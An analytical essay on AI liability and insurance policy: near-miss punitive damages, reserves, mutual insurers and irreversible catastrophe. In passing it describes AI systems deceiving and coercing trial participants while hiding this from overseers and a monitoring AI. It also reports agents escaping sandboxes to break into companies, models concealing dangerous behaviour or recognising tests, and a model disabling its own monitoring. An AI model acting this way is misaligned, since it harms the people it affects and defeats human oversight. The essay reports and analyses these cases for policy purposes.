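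Victims can recover a little more by suing several companies. Most American states allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole award from any one responsible company, which can then recover shares from the others. But if the model's developer and the firms that adapted and sold it were worth $80 billion together, they could cover only 8% of a $1 trillion harm.

Potential profits make the problem worse. Weil gives the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected gain is $50 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million risk of losing them is an expected loss of $80 billion. The expected loss exceeds the expected gain even without counting future generations, yet the company still has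 a strong incentive to take the gamble.

### Charging for the near miss

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes collecting damages before the worst disasters, since nobody can collect after them. A developer responsible for a near miss would pay punitive damages based on the catastrophe that could have happened, on top of compensating victims for the harm they suffered.

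In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk was $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

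This makes the developer face the full $2 billion only if such a deployment is certain to end in a near miss. If one deployment in ten did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. In the interview, Weil describes spreading the expected cost of catastrophe across the cases that courts can handle. In the simplest version, the extra damages in each case are

D = pH / q

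where p is the probability of the catastrophe, H is its cost, and q is the probability of a related near miss. A one-in-a-million risk of $10 trillion in harm is worth $10 million. If related near misses occur once in 100 deployments, each should carry $1 billion in extra damages. A developer then expects to pay $10 million per deployment, the same as the harm it risks.

Weil would also adjust the award according to how much the precautions against the smaller harm reduce the larger risk. If preventing the fraud in the clinical trial would require fixing the tendency that could lead to catastrophe, the award should be high. But if a simple rule about recruiting patients would prevent it, a high award would mostly lead developers to add such rules, which would do little to reduce the larger risk.

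### Whether there would be enough near misses

Weil's remedy works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If they are rare, each one has to carry so large an award that the developer becomes judgment-proof again. For the same $10 million risk and a developer worth $50 billion, the figures are:

| Probability of a near miss | Extra damages needed | Share the developer could pay |
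|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | 100% |
| 1 in 5,000 | $50 billion | 100%, leaving it with nothing |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 trillion | 5% |

In general, the number of near misses per catastrophe has to be at least the catastrophe's cost divided by the developer's worth, which here is 200.

The incidents of 2026 are encouraging for Weil in this respect, because models from several developers broke into real systems within months of one another and did only modest damage. But if a future model conceals its behavior until it can do great harm, its developer might see no near misses. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his method wouldn't work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to be preceded by a warning, and that developers would have too little reason to reduce them. He doubts that such risks are typical, but says in the interview that he doesn't know how often near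 misses would precede different kinds of disaster.

He adds that developers need only expect near misses, and that ideally the threat of huge awards would make them careful enough to prevent any. This works if the precautions also reduce the larger danger, but developers may find it cheaper to suppress just the small incidents.

For example, a developer might train a model to avoid the kinds of fraud that lead to lawsuits. If this cuts near misses from 1 in 100 deployments to 1 in 1,000 and leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the developer's expected extra damages fall from $10 million to $1 million. A court could restore the incentive by raising each award tenfold, to $10 billion, but only if it knew that near misses had become rarer because the danger was better hidden and not because the model was safer. Weil acknowledges this problem, and his adjustment for related precautions is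 meant to address it, but a court would need to understand the model very well to apply it correctly.

### Juries, estimates and due process

Near-miss damages also require a jury to estimate how likely an unrealized catastrophe was. Liability appealed to skeptics partly because ordinary damages require no such forecast, since the harm has already happened.

Expert witnesses would disagree widely about the risk. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, one expert might put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, an expected loss of $1 billion. Another might put it at 1 in a billion, an expected loss of $10,000. The jury would have to choose a figure in that range, and even the people who have studied the incident most closely disagree about how near it came to something worse.

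Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A regulator has to make it before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can use the evidence of how a particular system failed. He argues that juries' estimates don't have to be accurate, as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

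The first reply is persuasive, but the second needs a qualification. Erratic juries would weaken deterrence even if their awards were right on average, because bankruptcy limits how much a developer can pay. If the correct award is $1 billion and juries give $100 billion in one case out of 100 and nothing in the rest, the average is still $1 billion. But a developer worth $50 billion can pay only half of the large award, so it expects to pay $500 million per case.

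Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, is more pessimistic. He expects courts to produce ad hoc estimates that leave out much of the available information, and thinks it may be hard to find smaller harms that reliably track the uninsurable risks. The resulting awards would give developers such an unclear signal that they might consider good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research. Trout would instead charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts. Developers would then know the price of a risk before taking it, though the fee would depend on forecasts even more openly than Weil's damages do.

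The legal obstacles are also considerable. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits the size of awards, and the Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that it rarely allows punitive damages well above nine times the compensatory damages. In Weil's clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensatory damages.

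Weil doesn't expect courts to make these changes. Economists had argued decades earlier that punitive damages, even without malice, should make up for the wrongdoers who escape being sued, and courts did not adopt the idea. He puts more hope in legislation. A state statute could drop the malice requirement and would warn developers in advance, which might answer part of the due process objection. It would also take effect sooner than changes made through a series of court cases. But the extreme ratio would remain, and no statute can override the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution.

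### Centerpiece or gap-filler

Weil wrote his 2024 essay in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued in *Lawfare* that tort law should have an important but subsidiary role. By Weil's account, they saw it mostly as a "gap-filler" until the government established proper regulation. They doubted that it could handle very large harms, thought legal doctrine might develop too slowly, and worried that some developers would press ahead despite the risk of being sued.

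They also worried that strict liability would hold back innovation, which is a reasonable concern. Suppose the agent that earned $2 million and did $4 million of harm also gave its users $5 million in value beyond what they paid. Society would be better off with the agent, but strict liability would still keep it off the market. Weil's answer is to subsidize such benefits directly and still make developers pay for the harm. That is correct in principle, but the government would have to identify which AI products deserve a subsidy, which is not much easier than deciding which ones need a safety rule.

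To restrain reckless developers, Weil would require companies to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, so that they also have to convince an insurer to cover them. As he acknowledges, this already works partly as prevention, because a developer that can't get coverage or raise enough capital of its own can't deploy.

Weil also lists harms that tort law can't reach. Election interference rarely gives anyone grounds to sue. If one company publishes research that helps its rivals catch up, and the leading company cuts corners to stay ahead and causes an accident, no court would hold the company that published the research responsible. Foreign developers may have no assets that an American court can seize, and governments are often immune from lawsuits and respond weakly to financial penalties. He accepts that the theft of models by hostile states may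 require some direct regulation.

These concessions narrow the disagreement. Weil has the better argument when a developer can reduce a risk in ways a regulator wouldn't think of and can pay for its mistakes. For the largest harms, Van der Merwe and his coauthors are more convincing, because near-miss damages depend on untested assumptions and on a legal change that Weil himself thinks courts are unlikely to make.

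### A warning from cybersecurity

Experience with hacking gives another reason not to expect too much of liability. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on it in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance: Lessons From Cybersecurity* (2025). The comparison is natural because a software failure can involve a developer, a careless customer and a criminal, and a victim has to establish which of them caused the loss.

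A company that fears lawsuits can also spend money just to look careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that critics of using insurance as regulation, including Schwarcz, have found insurers encouraging customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

Hiding information could be especially harmful in AI. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching its old test runs, and then disclosed them. Under Weil's rule, each one might have exposed the company to a punitive award many times larger than the damage, so its lawyers might reasonably have advised against the search. Near-miss damages could therefore discourage the disclosures that let other developers learn from an incident, unless the law also required companies to report incidents and punished concealment.

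### What pending cases and bills would change

The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide could establish when a developer owes its users a duty of care and whether courts treat a chatbot as a product. Those rulings would affect liability for ordinary harms that a company can pay for. They wouldn't make a developer pay for a catastrophe that could have happened but didn't. If the cases settle, even the questions about duty of care and product status would stay open.

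Some proposals would answer these questions by statute. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safety, drafted a model state law that defines frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else has substantially altered the model. The institute's separate strict liability bill (2026) would let victims sue as a class and would void contracts that shift a developer's liability to others. It would also give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury, which would help with harms that take a long time to appear. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue. For the largest risks, however, it could shift only the losses that those companies are able to pay.

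Congress took up AI developers' liability after the summer's break-ins. A September draft of a Senate bill would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators from both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that it would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

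The most ambitious federal proposal is the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft on December 2, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Hugging Face break-in closely fits that description, because OpenAI hadn't told its agents to attack the company and Hugging Face wasn't a customer in the test. Under the bill, a victim in that position would have a much clearer claim, particularly if it didn't have to prove carelessness.

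Liability for unintended actions would not solve the judgment-proof problem unless courts could also make developers pay for catastrophes that were narrowly avoided. When the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed an AI developer's proposal for regulating the industry, it found the promise of liability for severe harms the hardest part to define precisely.

The SAFE AI Act would supplement damages with mandatory incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. States could adopt stronger protections, which leaves room for strict liability laws like the model bills. The sponsors have in effect sided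 with van der Merwe and his coauthors by making regulation primary and liability secondary. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.

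## How reserves and insurance could absorb AI losses

Liability deters a developer less when it couldn't pay the damages, so governments could make developers set money aside or buy insurance before anything goes wrong, as they have long done with banks. No country has such a system for AI yet, but several designs exist, and insurers have begun to show how much of the risk they will accept.

### A reserve for an AI developer

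The most direct design is a capital-adequacy charge, which would make a developer hold reserves in proportion to the risk of its systems. Suppose regulators set the charge at 2% of yearly revenue from chatbots and 20% of yearly revenue from agents that can move money. A developer that earned $10 billion from chatbots and $2 billion from agents would have to reserve $200 million for chatbots and $400 million for agents. A lower rate for safer agents would give the developer a financial reason to improve their safety.

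Those percentages are invented, and regulators would have so little data that they would more or less have to invent theirs too. A charge on revenue would also miss any model that doesn't earn money yet. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so the required reserve for them would have been zero.

If a developer holds its own reserve and goes bankrupt, victims may have to share the money with cloud providers and other creditors. A trust or an outside insurer would keep it separate. The rules also have to specify when the fund pays. If it pays only after a final court judgment, victims may wait for years, but if it pays on every reported incident, weak claims could drain it.

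When a bank's capital runs low, supervisors can stop it from paying dividends and press it to raise more before it fails. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer from releasing riskier systems until it had refilled its reserve. But the developer would need new money just after a serious accident, when investors would be least willing to provide it. Even without an accident, the developer couldn't spend the reserve on computing power. People who want AI to advance more slowly may like this, but most skeptics of regulation would not.

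### Mehta's buffers of time and testing

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Pranav Mehta (2026) applies bank rules to the models that developers use internally. These are often more capable than the models on sale, and most product regulation doesn't cover them.

In one layer of Mehta's system, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse, which would send each report to specialists who already had a response plan. Mehta wants to close the gap between finding a danger and acting on it, which lasted for weeks at OpenAI. The clearinghouse could also notice when the same attack worked on several companies' models, which no single company would see.

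The other layer decides how much protection each model needs. Mehta estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do with a measure he calls effective compute-at-risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

A model's score is C × A × R, where C is the computing power used to train it, A is its autonomy and R is its reach. A and R each range from 0 to 1. If C is 100, A is 0.8 and R is 0.5, the model scores 40. If the developer seals the same model in a sandbox and R drops to 0.01, the score falls to 0.8.

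The July break-in, in which OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes, shows how misleading that second score could be. Mehta partly anticipates this problem by proposing a minimum R for very capable models and rescoring a model whenever its reach changes. Much would depend on how high regulators set the minimum.

Two further measures are how thoroughly experts have tested the model and how consistently it behaves under pressure. Testing counts for more when the testers are independent and have full access. With Mehta's placeholder weights, 1,000 hours of testing by an independent tester who could only send the model questions would count as 200 hours.

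Under the proposal, a model with worrying scores needs a larger buffer, which consists of further testing, independent audits, slower deployment and tighter isolation. These measures don't compensate victims, so although the proposal uses banking terms, it is closer to prevention than to a reserve.

Mehta would also tighten the requirements when capabilities surge across the industry, much as bank regulators can demand more capital during a credit boom. He expects developers to game the scores, as banks have, so he wants standard scoring tables. Current bank rules limit gaming in a similar way, since a bank that calculates its risk with its own models can't report less than 72.5% of what the standard method gives. Standard tables would make the autonomy and reach scores harder to game, but they would help less with the behavior score, which could improve because a model had become better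 at recognizing tests.

He acknowledges that the analogy has weaknesses. Nobody can audit a model's capability the way an accountant audits a balance sheet, and AI can change within weeks. A central bank can lend the system money when bank buffers fail, but no equivalent rescue exists if a misaligned model spreads. The ratios could also give false assurance, and he proposes a voluntary pilot to test them.

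### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance brings in an outsider whose own money is at stake. It can also make developers less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. In his framework, Trout asks whether an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard.

Consider a developer worth $1 billion that has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion in harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would remove the risk.

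| | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with it | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can check the safeguard | $50 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can't check | $50 million | $70 million | No |

In the middle row, the premium makes the developer pay for the whole risk every year, including the part it would have escaped through bankruptcy. The bottom row shows moral hazard. The developer pays $50 million whatever it does and loses nothing in an accident, so it has even less reason to buy the safeguard than it had without insurance. The example also shows why Trout thinks a mandate is necessary, since no developer would volunteer to pay $50 million to cover a risk that costs it $10 million.

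Insurers can limit moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting its systems, requiring safeguards and refusing claims that result from gross negligence. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that even a crude premium will reduce the amount of risky activity developers take on if it rises with the scale of deployment, though it won't necessarily make them more careful about what they do deploy.

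Trout thinks insurers could correct several distortions besides developers' inability to pay for a disaster. Developers are racing for a huge market. Each pays for its own safety research while its rivals enjoy many of the benefits, and each would suffer from another company's accident, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island. Young companies also tend to neglect the risk of rare disasters, and the company most willing to race ahead probably underestimates the danger most. An insurer that covers the whole industry gains from safety research wherever it is used, just as a fire insurer that covers a whole street gains when any house becomes less flammable.

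Trout expects insurance to help least when a product harms its buyers, because they, unlike third parties, can take their business elsewhere. His 2025 example of a catastrophic accident harming third parties was a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. A smaller incident of this kind happened the following July.

For these reasons Trout favors a narrow mandate that covers catastrophes and leaves routine losses to the market. The mandate would also bar "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive may be a sensible way to organize savings, but the parent still pays for its own accidents, and a subsidiary is unlikely to challenge its owner. Trout would prefer one specialized insurer for the few leading developers. That insurer couldn't rely on averaging out many small losses, so it would have to study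 the danger closely, monitor its customers and insist on safeguards.

The accuracy of early nuclear insurers is his best precedent. They estimated about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one every 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is one every four years or one every 200 years. The insurers were roughly right, but their record is weak evidence of how well anyone can price the loss of control over AI.

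Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which provides AI insurance, though he completed this research before joining. He cites good evidence for the central mechanism from outside AI. Studies of environmental damage, including from drilling, found that companies took more risks when bankruptcy limited their losses and that compulsory insurance could improve their behavior. Theorists are less sure that insurance is better than a simple reserve. Reserves may work better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how much damage the accident does.

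### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani proposed that the leading developers insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, they recall that Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire mutual in Philadelphia in 1752, and that it encouraged people to build in brick.

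Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance a year of causing a $10 billion loss. A developer acting alone would have to reserve the full $10 billion to cover its losses in 999 years out of 1,000. If the five pooled their reserves, they would need only $20 billion, or $4 billion each, for the same protection, because three or more of them would almost never have such a loss in the same year. Pooling would save nothing if a shared flaw made all five fail together.

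A mutual's supervision is more valuable than the money it saves its members. Members have a financial reason to ask why a rival let a suspicious test continue, and enough expertise to understand the answer. No single member would control the board, so a mutual would be more independent than a captive insurer. But all the members want to build powerful AI quickly, and they might agree on standards that suit them all. They might also hesitate to show competitors the details of an embarrassing incident.

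Trout thinks the government could encourage a mutual just by signaling that it wouldn't oppose one. If that failed, it could require coverage and push insurers into a joint pool, probably with higher premiums and more hostile relations. A proposal described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would instead make frontier developers share any liability that one of them couldn't pay. They would then have a strong reason to watch one another and perhaps to form a mutual. But a careful developer would also have to pay for a reckless one, which is hard to defend unless the careful one has real power to intervene.

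### How much insurers will cover today

Insurers currently offer AI developers far less cover than these plans would require. In October 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to CSIS. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. In established lines such as property insurance, a single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover.

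Businesses that use AI can buy specialty policies, but the limits are small. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Standard insurers are preparing to stop covering AI-related damage. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude it from corporate policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company might lose coverage merely because a plaintiff alleged that it used AI.

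The 80% figure measures permission to exclude AI, which some insurers may not use. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. Many older policies also still cover AI by default because they don't mention it. CSIS cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents lies in this "silent" coverage, which insurers haven't priced. Insurers could withdraw it quickly after a large loss, or it could turn out to be narrower than customers think. For example, a policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover the actions of a rogue AI agent.

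Customers can't expect AI developers to cover the rest of their losses either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A company that pays $100,000 a year and loses $10 million because of a model's error could recover at most 1% of its loss. Developers protect customers against some copyright claims, but not against claims for injury, discrimination or fraud.

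Insurers' retreat from covering AI is awkward for skeptics of strict regulation. Many companies can't work with clients or borrow money without insurance, so CSIS argues that an activity nobody will insure is effectively prohibited. If insurers refuse to cover AI, cautious businesses may avoid it even without a regulator telling them to.

### What Anthropic could pay for itself

In the prospectus for its initial public offering, Anthropic disclosed that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the scale of harm an AI incident could cause, and that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover it, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Insurers may also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).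 Anthropic also told investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

Companies list remote dangers in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning in Anthropic's filing is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is much better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic has tried to buy it. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for the $1.5 billion settlement. Anthropic has also promised to cover certain losses of other parties without a cap.

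Anthropic's own resources are much larger than its insurance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. That could cover its copyright settlement more than 80 times over. A loss the size of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which cost about $10 billion worldwide, would take less than 8% of the money. A loss of $150 billion, roughly what the September 11 attacks cost the United States, would take all of it and leave $19 billion unpaid.

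That comparison is too generous, because Anthropic also needs the money for other commitments. By November, it had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). The money on hand would cover only about 15% of them. The payments are spread over years and future revenue should cover many of them, but a serious accident could drive away the customers who provide that revenue. Suppliers and victims would then have competing claims on the remaining money.

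Anthropic also could not quickly refill a large reserve from its earnings. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and at that rate it would need more than six years to save $50 billion. In the third quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million. For now, a large reserve would have to come from money that investors provided for growth.

Anthropic's accounts also show why regulators couldn't simply copy the banks' definition of capital. The company reported enormous net losses in 2026, mainly because its share price rose, which increased the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. A reserve rule would have to measure the money available after an accident, ignoring both accounting losses of this kind and the company's share price, which the accident could destroy.

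### Which tests of insurability AI fails

The insurance industry often uses nine criteria to judge whether private insurers can cover a new risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set them out in 1982. Five concern the losses, which should occur at random and often enough to measure, have a tolerable maximum and a predictable average, and involve no large gap between what the customer and the insurer know. Two concern the market, which needs adequate premiums and acceptable coverage limits. The last two require the insurance to be legal and consistent with public policy.

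The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI. It found that, under traditional insurance models, generative AI violates three of them outright: the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the knowledge gap. Five others posed some challenges, and only one posed minimal challenges.

The average loss from AI errors is hard to estimate because the same kind of error can have very different costs. CSIS gives examples of false AI-generated content that range from an award of 812 Canadian dollars against Air Canada to a $110 million defamation claim against Google. Narrower policies can help. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover that pays when a particular AI system falls short of an agreed level of accuracy. Munich Re can test the system first and limit what it will pay, so it doesn't need to know the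 average cost of AI errors in general.

Better inspection could also help insurers understand how their customers use AI. In a survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, many couldn't tell whether their customers were using AI in the ordinary course of business. A related problem may be adverse selection. In the Geneva Association's own survey, companies that use generative AI heavily, or have already had a serious incident, tended to be more interested in insurance. If insurers can't tell these customers from safer ones and charge everyone the same, the safer ones may decide that the premium isn't worth paying.

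The maximum possible loss is the hardest of the three to fix. An insurer can limit what it pays each customer, but thousands of customers may claim at once if they rely on the same faulty model. The insurer can reduce its total exposure by selling fewer policies, but that leaves more businesses without cover.

### The precedent of cyber insurance

Skeptics can reply that new insurance markets often start with exclusions and narrow coverage. The first significant cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s with narrow protection and very low limits. Insurers then removed digital risks from standard policies while specialists learned to cover them. Large data breaches at companies such as Target and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 provided years of loss data, and roughly 20 years after the first policies, cyber insurance had become a business worth billions of dollars a year. AI insurers seem to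 be following the same sequence, so today's exclusions may be an early stage of a market that will eventually work.

This is a good reply for ordinary losses. AI insurers may have some advantages. Trout notes that they can test a live model quite cheaply by trying to make it fail, and already know what a copyright lawsuit costs. Demand is also strong. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% wanted cover for AI threats, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it.

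But cyber insurers became profitable well before they learned to make their customers safer. Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers competed mainly on price and breadth of coverage, enforced weak security requirements inconsistently, and may have financed more ransomware attacks by reimbursing ransom payments. Trout reports more recent improvements, such as continuous scanning of customers' systems and a consensus on requiring certain security controls. Those improvements took two decades, and on the same schedule AI insurance would mature around 2046.

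CSIS also argues that cyber losses were easier to pool because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others. This overstates the difference, since NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage each hit many companies at once and cyber insurance survived both. AI losses may still be harder to pool, because one model can be used in hiring, medicine and banking at the same time. Attackers also move faster now. CSIS cites an estimate that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. Insurers set premiums once a year, so a policy could be out of date soon after they sell it.

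### From ordinary claims to catastrophes

Existing reserves and insurance can cover routine failures. Specialty insurers will cover losses in the tens of millions of dollars for some businesses, and OpenAI could buy a few hundred million dollars of coverage. The richest developers could probably pay several billion from their own funds, and perhaps tens of billions if they gave up some of their plans. A startup or small clinic that uses their models lacks these resources and may have to absorb a loss that the developer could easily have paid.

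Larger losses, up to perhaps the low hundreds of billions, would need new institutions. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on incident data, standards and monitoring. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for developers and an industry pool for recurring losses. Federally backed reinsurance would cover losses above those two layers, similar to existing programs for nuclear accidents and terrorism.

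Financial markets could supply more money through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends for risks that traditional insurers can't handle. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs, and that money helps pay for the damage. They might accept less interest from a developer with better safeguards. The bond would need a trigger that everyone could verify, which is fairly easy for a week-long outage but much harder for slow corruption of financial records.

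No realistic private reserve would cover a loss of many trillions of dollars. The COVID-19 pandemic cost that much in the United States alone, and the country recovered without such a reserve, though people bore much of the loss themselves. After extinction or a permanent loss of human control, there would be no recovery to finance, so an insurer could help only beforehand, by refusing to cover developers with inadequate safeguards.

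## Irreversible harm and the argument that prevention must come first

An insurer that refuses to cover a reckless developer is practicing prevention, because it acts before anything goes wrong. How far the law should also act in advance depends largely on which AI harms people can undo.

### What repair can restore

| Harm | What people can do afterwards | What they can't get back |
|---|---|---|
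| Lost money or a service outage | Pay for the loss and restart the service | Usually nothing |
| Leaked data | Replace passwords and keys, compensate the victims | Secrecy |
| Published model weights | Defend the systems the model could attack | Control over who runs the model |
| Deaths | Compensate families and remove the cause | The people who died |
| Lasting erosion of institutions | Rebuild over years or decades | The lost years, and perhaps the people able to rebuild |
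| Permanent loss of human control | Nothing | The power to repair anything |

A refund comes closest to fully repairing the harm, though even an outage can do lasting damage if a small firm goes bankrupt before compensation arrives. After a data leak, a company can change its passwords but not its patients' medical histories.

Publishing a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, is irreversible but not necessarily harmful. OpenAI could quickly withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. If the company had published the weights, anyone with a copy could have kept running the flattering version. A weak model can circulate forever without doing much damage, but nobody could recall a model that turned out to be good at designing viruses.

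A death is irreversible for the person and the family, but society survives and can prevent similar deaths. Aviation became safer largely because investigators learned from fatal crashes. Damaged institutions recover more slowly. If a city's newspapers close because their readers switch to AI summaries, a later subsidy can pay for new offices, but it can't quickly replace experienced reporters or restore the public's trust.

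A permanent loss of human control differs from all of these because courts, insurers and engineers can correct a failure only while people can still change what AI systems do.

### Bostrom's argument about existential risk

The case for putting prevention first owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions of existential risk remain the most popular, according to Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk*. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as one that would either wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically limit its future.

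Bostrom argues that people learned to handle epidemics, earthquakes, wars and industrial accidents because these happened many times, and survivors could change their habits and laws after each one. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to do that. Society therefore can't handle this class of disaster by waiting to see what goes wrong and then correcting it. It has to act on foresight, before it has an example to study.

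This is hard to dispute, but it is conditional. It covers how to treat an existential risk and leaves open whether AI poses one.

### Why no reserve appears in the arithmetic

If a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A catastrophe with a 0.5% chance of happening each year has a 22% chance of happening within 50 years and a 39% chance within a century. A $10 billion accident with the same yearly chance is just as likely, but society can pay for it and recover, so it matters a great deal whether anyone has saved the money. Savings can't change the outcome of an unrecoverable catastrophe, so people can only lower its yearly chance or shorten the period of danger. Halving the yearly chance cuts the 50-year figure to about 12%.

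The result depends heavily on the assumption that p stays constant. If the yearly chance starts at 0.5% and falls by a tenth each year as developers learn, the total chance stays just under 5% over any number of years. If it instead rises by a tenth each year as AI becomes more capable, the total exceeds 99% within 50 years. Learning from small failures can therefore matter a great deal even when the harm is irreversible, provided that it also reduces the risk of the large failure.

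### Having to succeed on the first critical try

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. Their reason, as Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* summarizes it, is that nobody knows how to ensure that a very advanced AI acts in line with human interests.

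They argue that people can survive and study the failures of current AI systems because these systems can't overpower humanity. Once an AI system is capable enough to overpower humanity if it tried, people in their view depend on safety methods tested only on weaker systems. If the methods fail, nobody gets to improve them. Yudkowsky had written bluntly in a 2023 article for *Time*, excerpted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that people who get superintelligence wrong the first time don't learn from the mistake, because they are dead.

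Yudkowsky defends this idea with examples from outside AI in his 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update to preserve its aging battery. They had planned for errors, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so no later correction could reach it. An AI model that disabled its own monitoring would cause a similar problem.

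Yudkowsky's other main example is the fall of France in 1940. French generals had studied the First World War, built expensive fortifications and calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest. The Germans got through faster. The invasion was gradual in the sense that one battalion followed another, but France had no time to rebuild its defenses between battalions.

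These stories show that a gradual process can still allow only one try, but not that the try will probably fail. One reader pointed out in the comments on *Irretrievability* that Germany's plan also had only one chance, and it worked.

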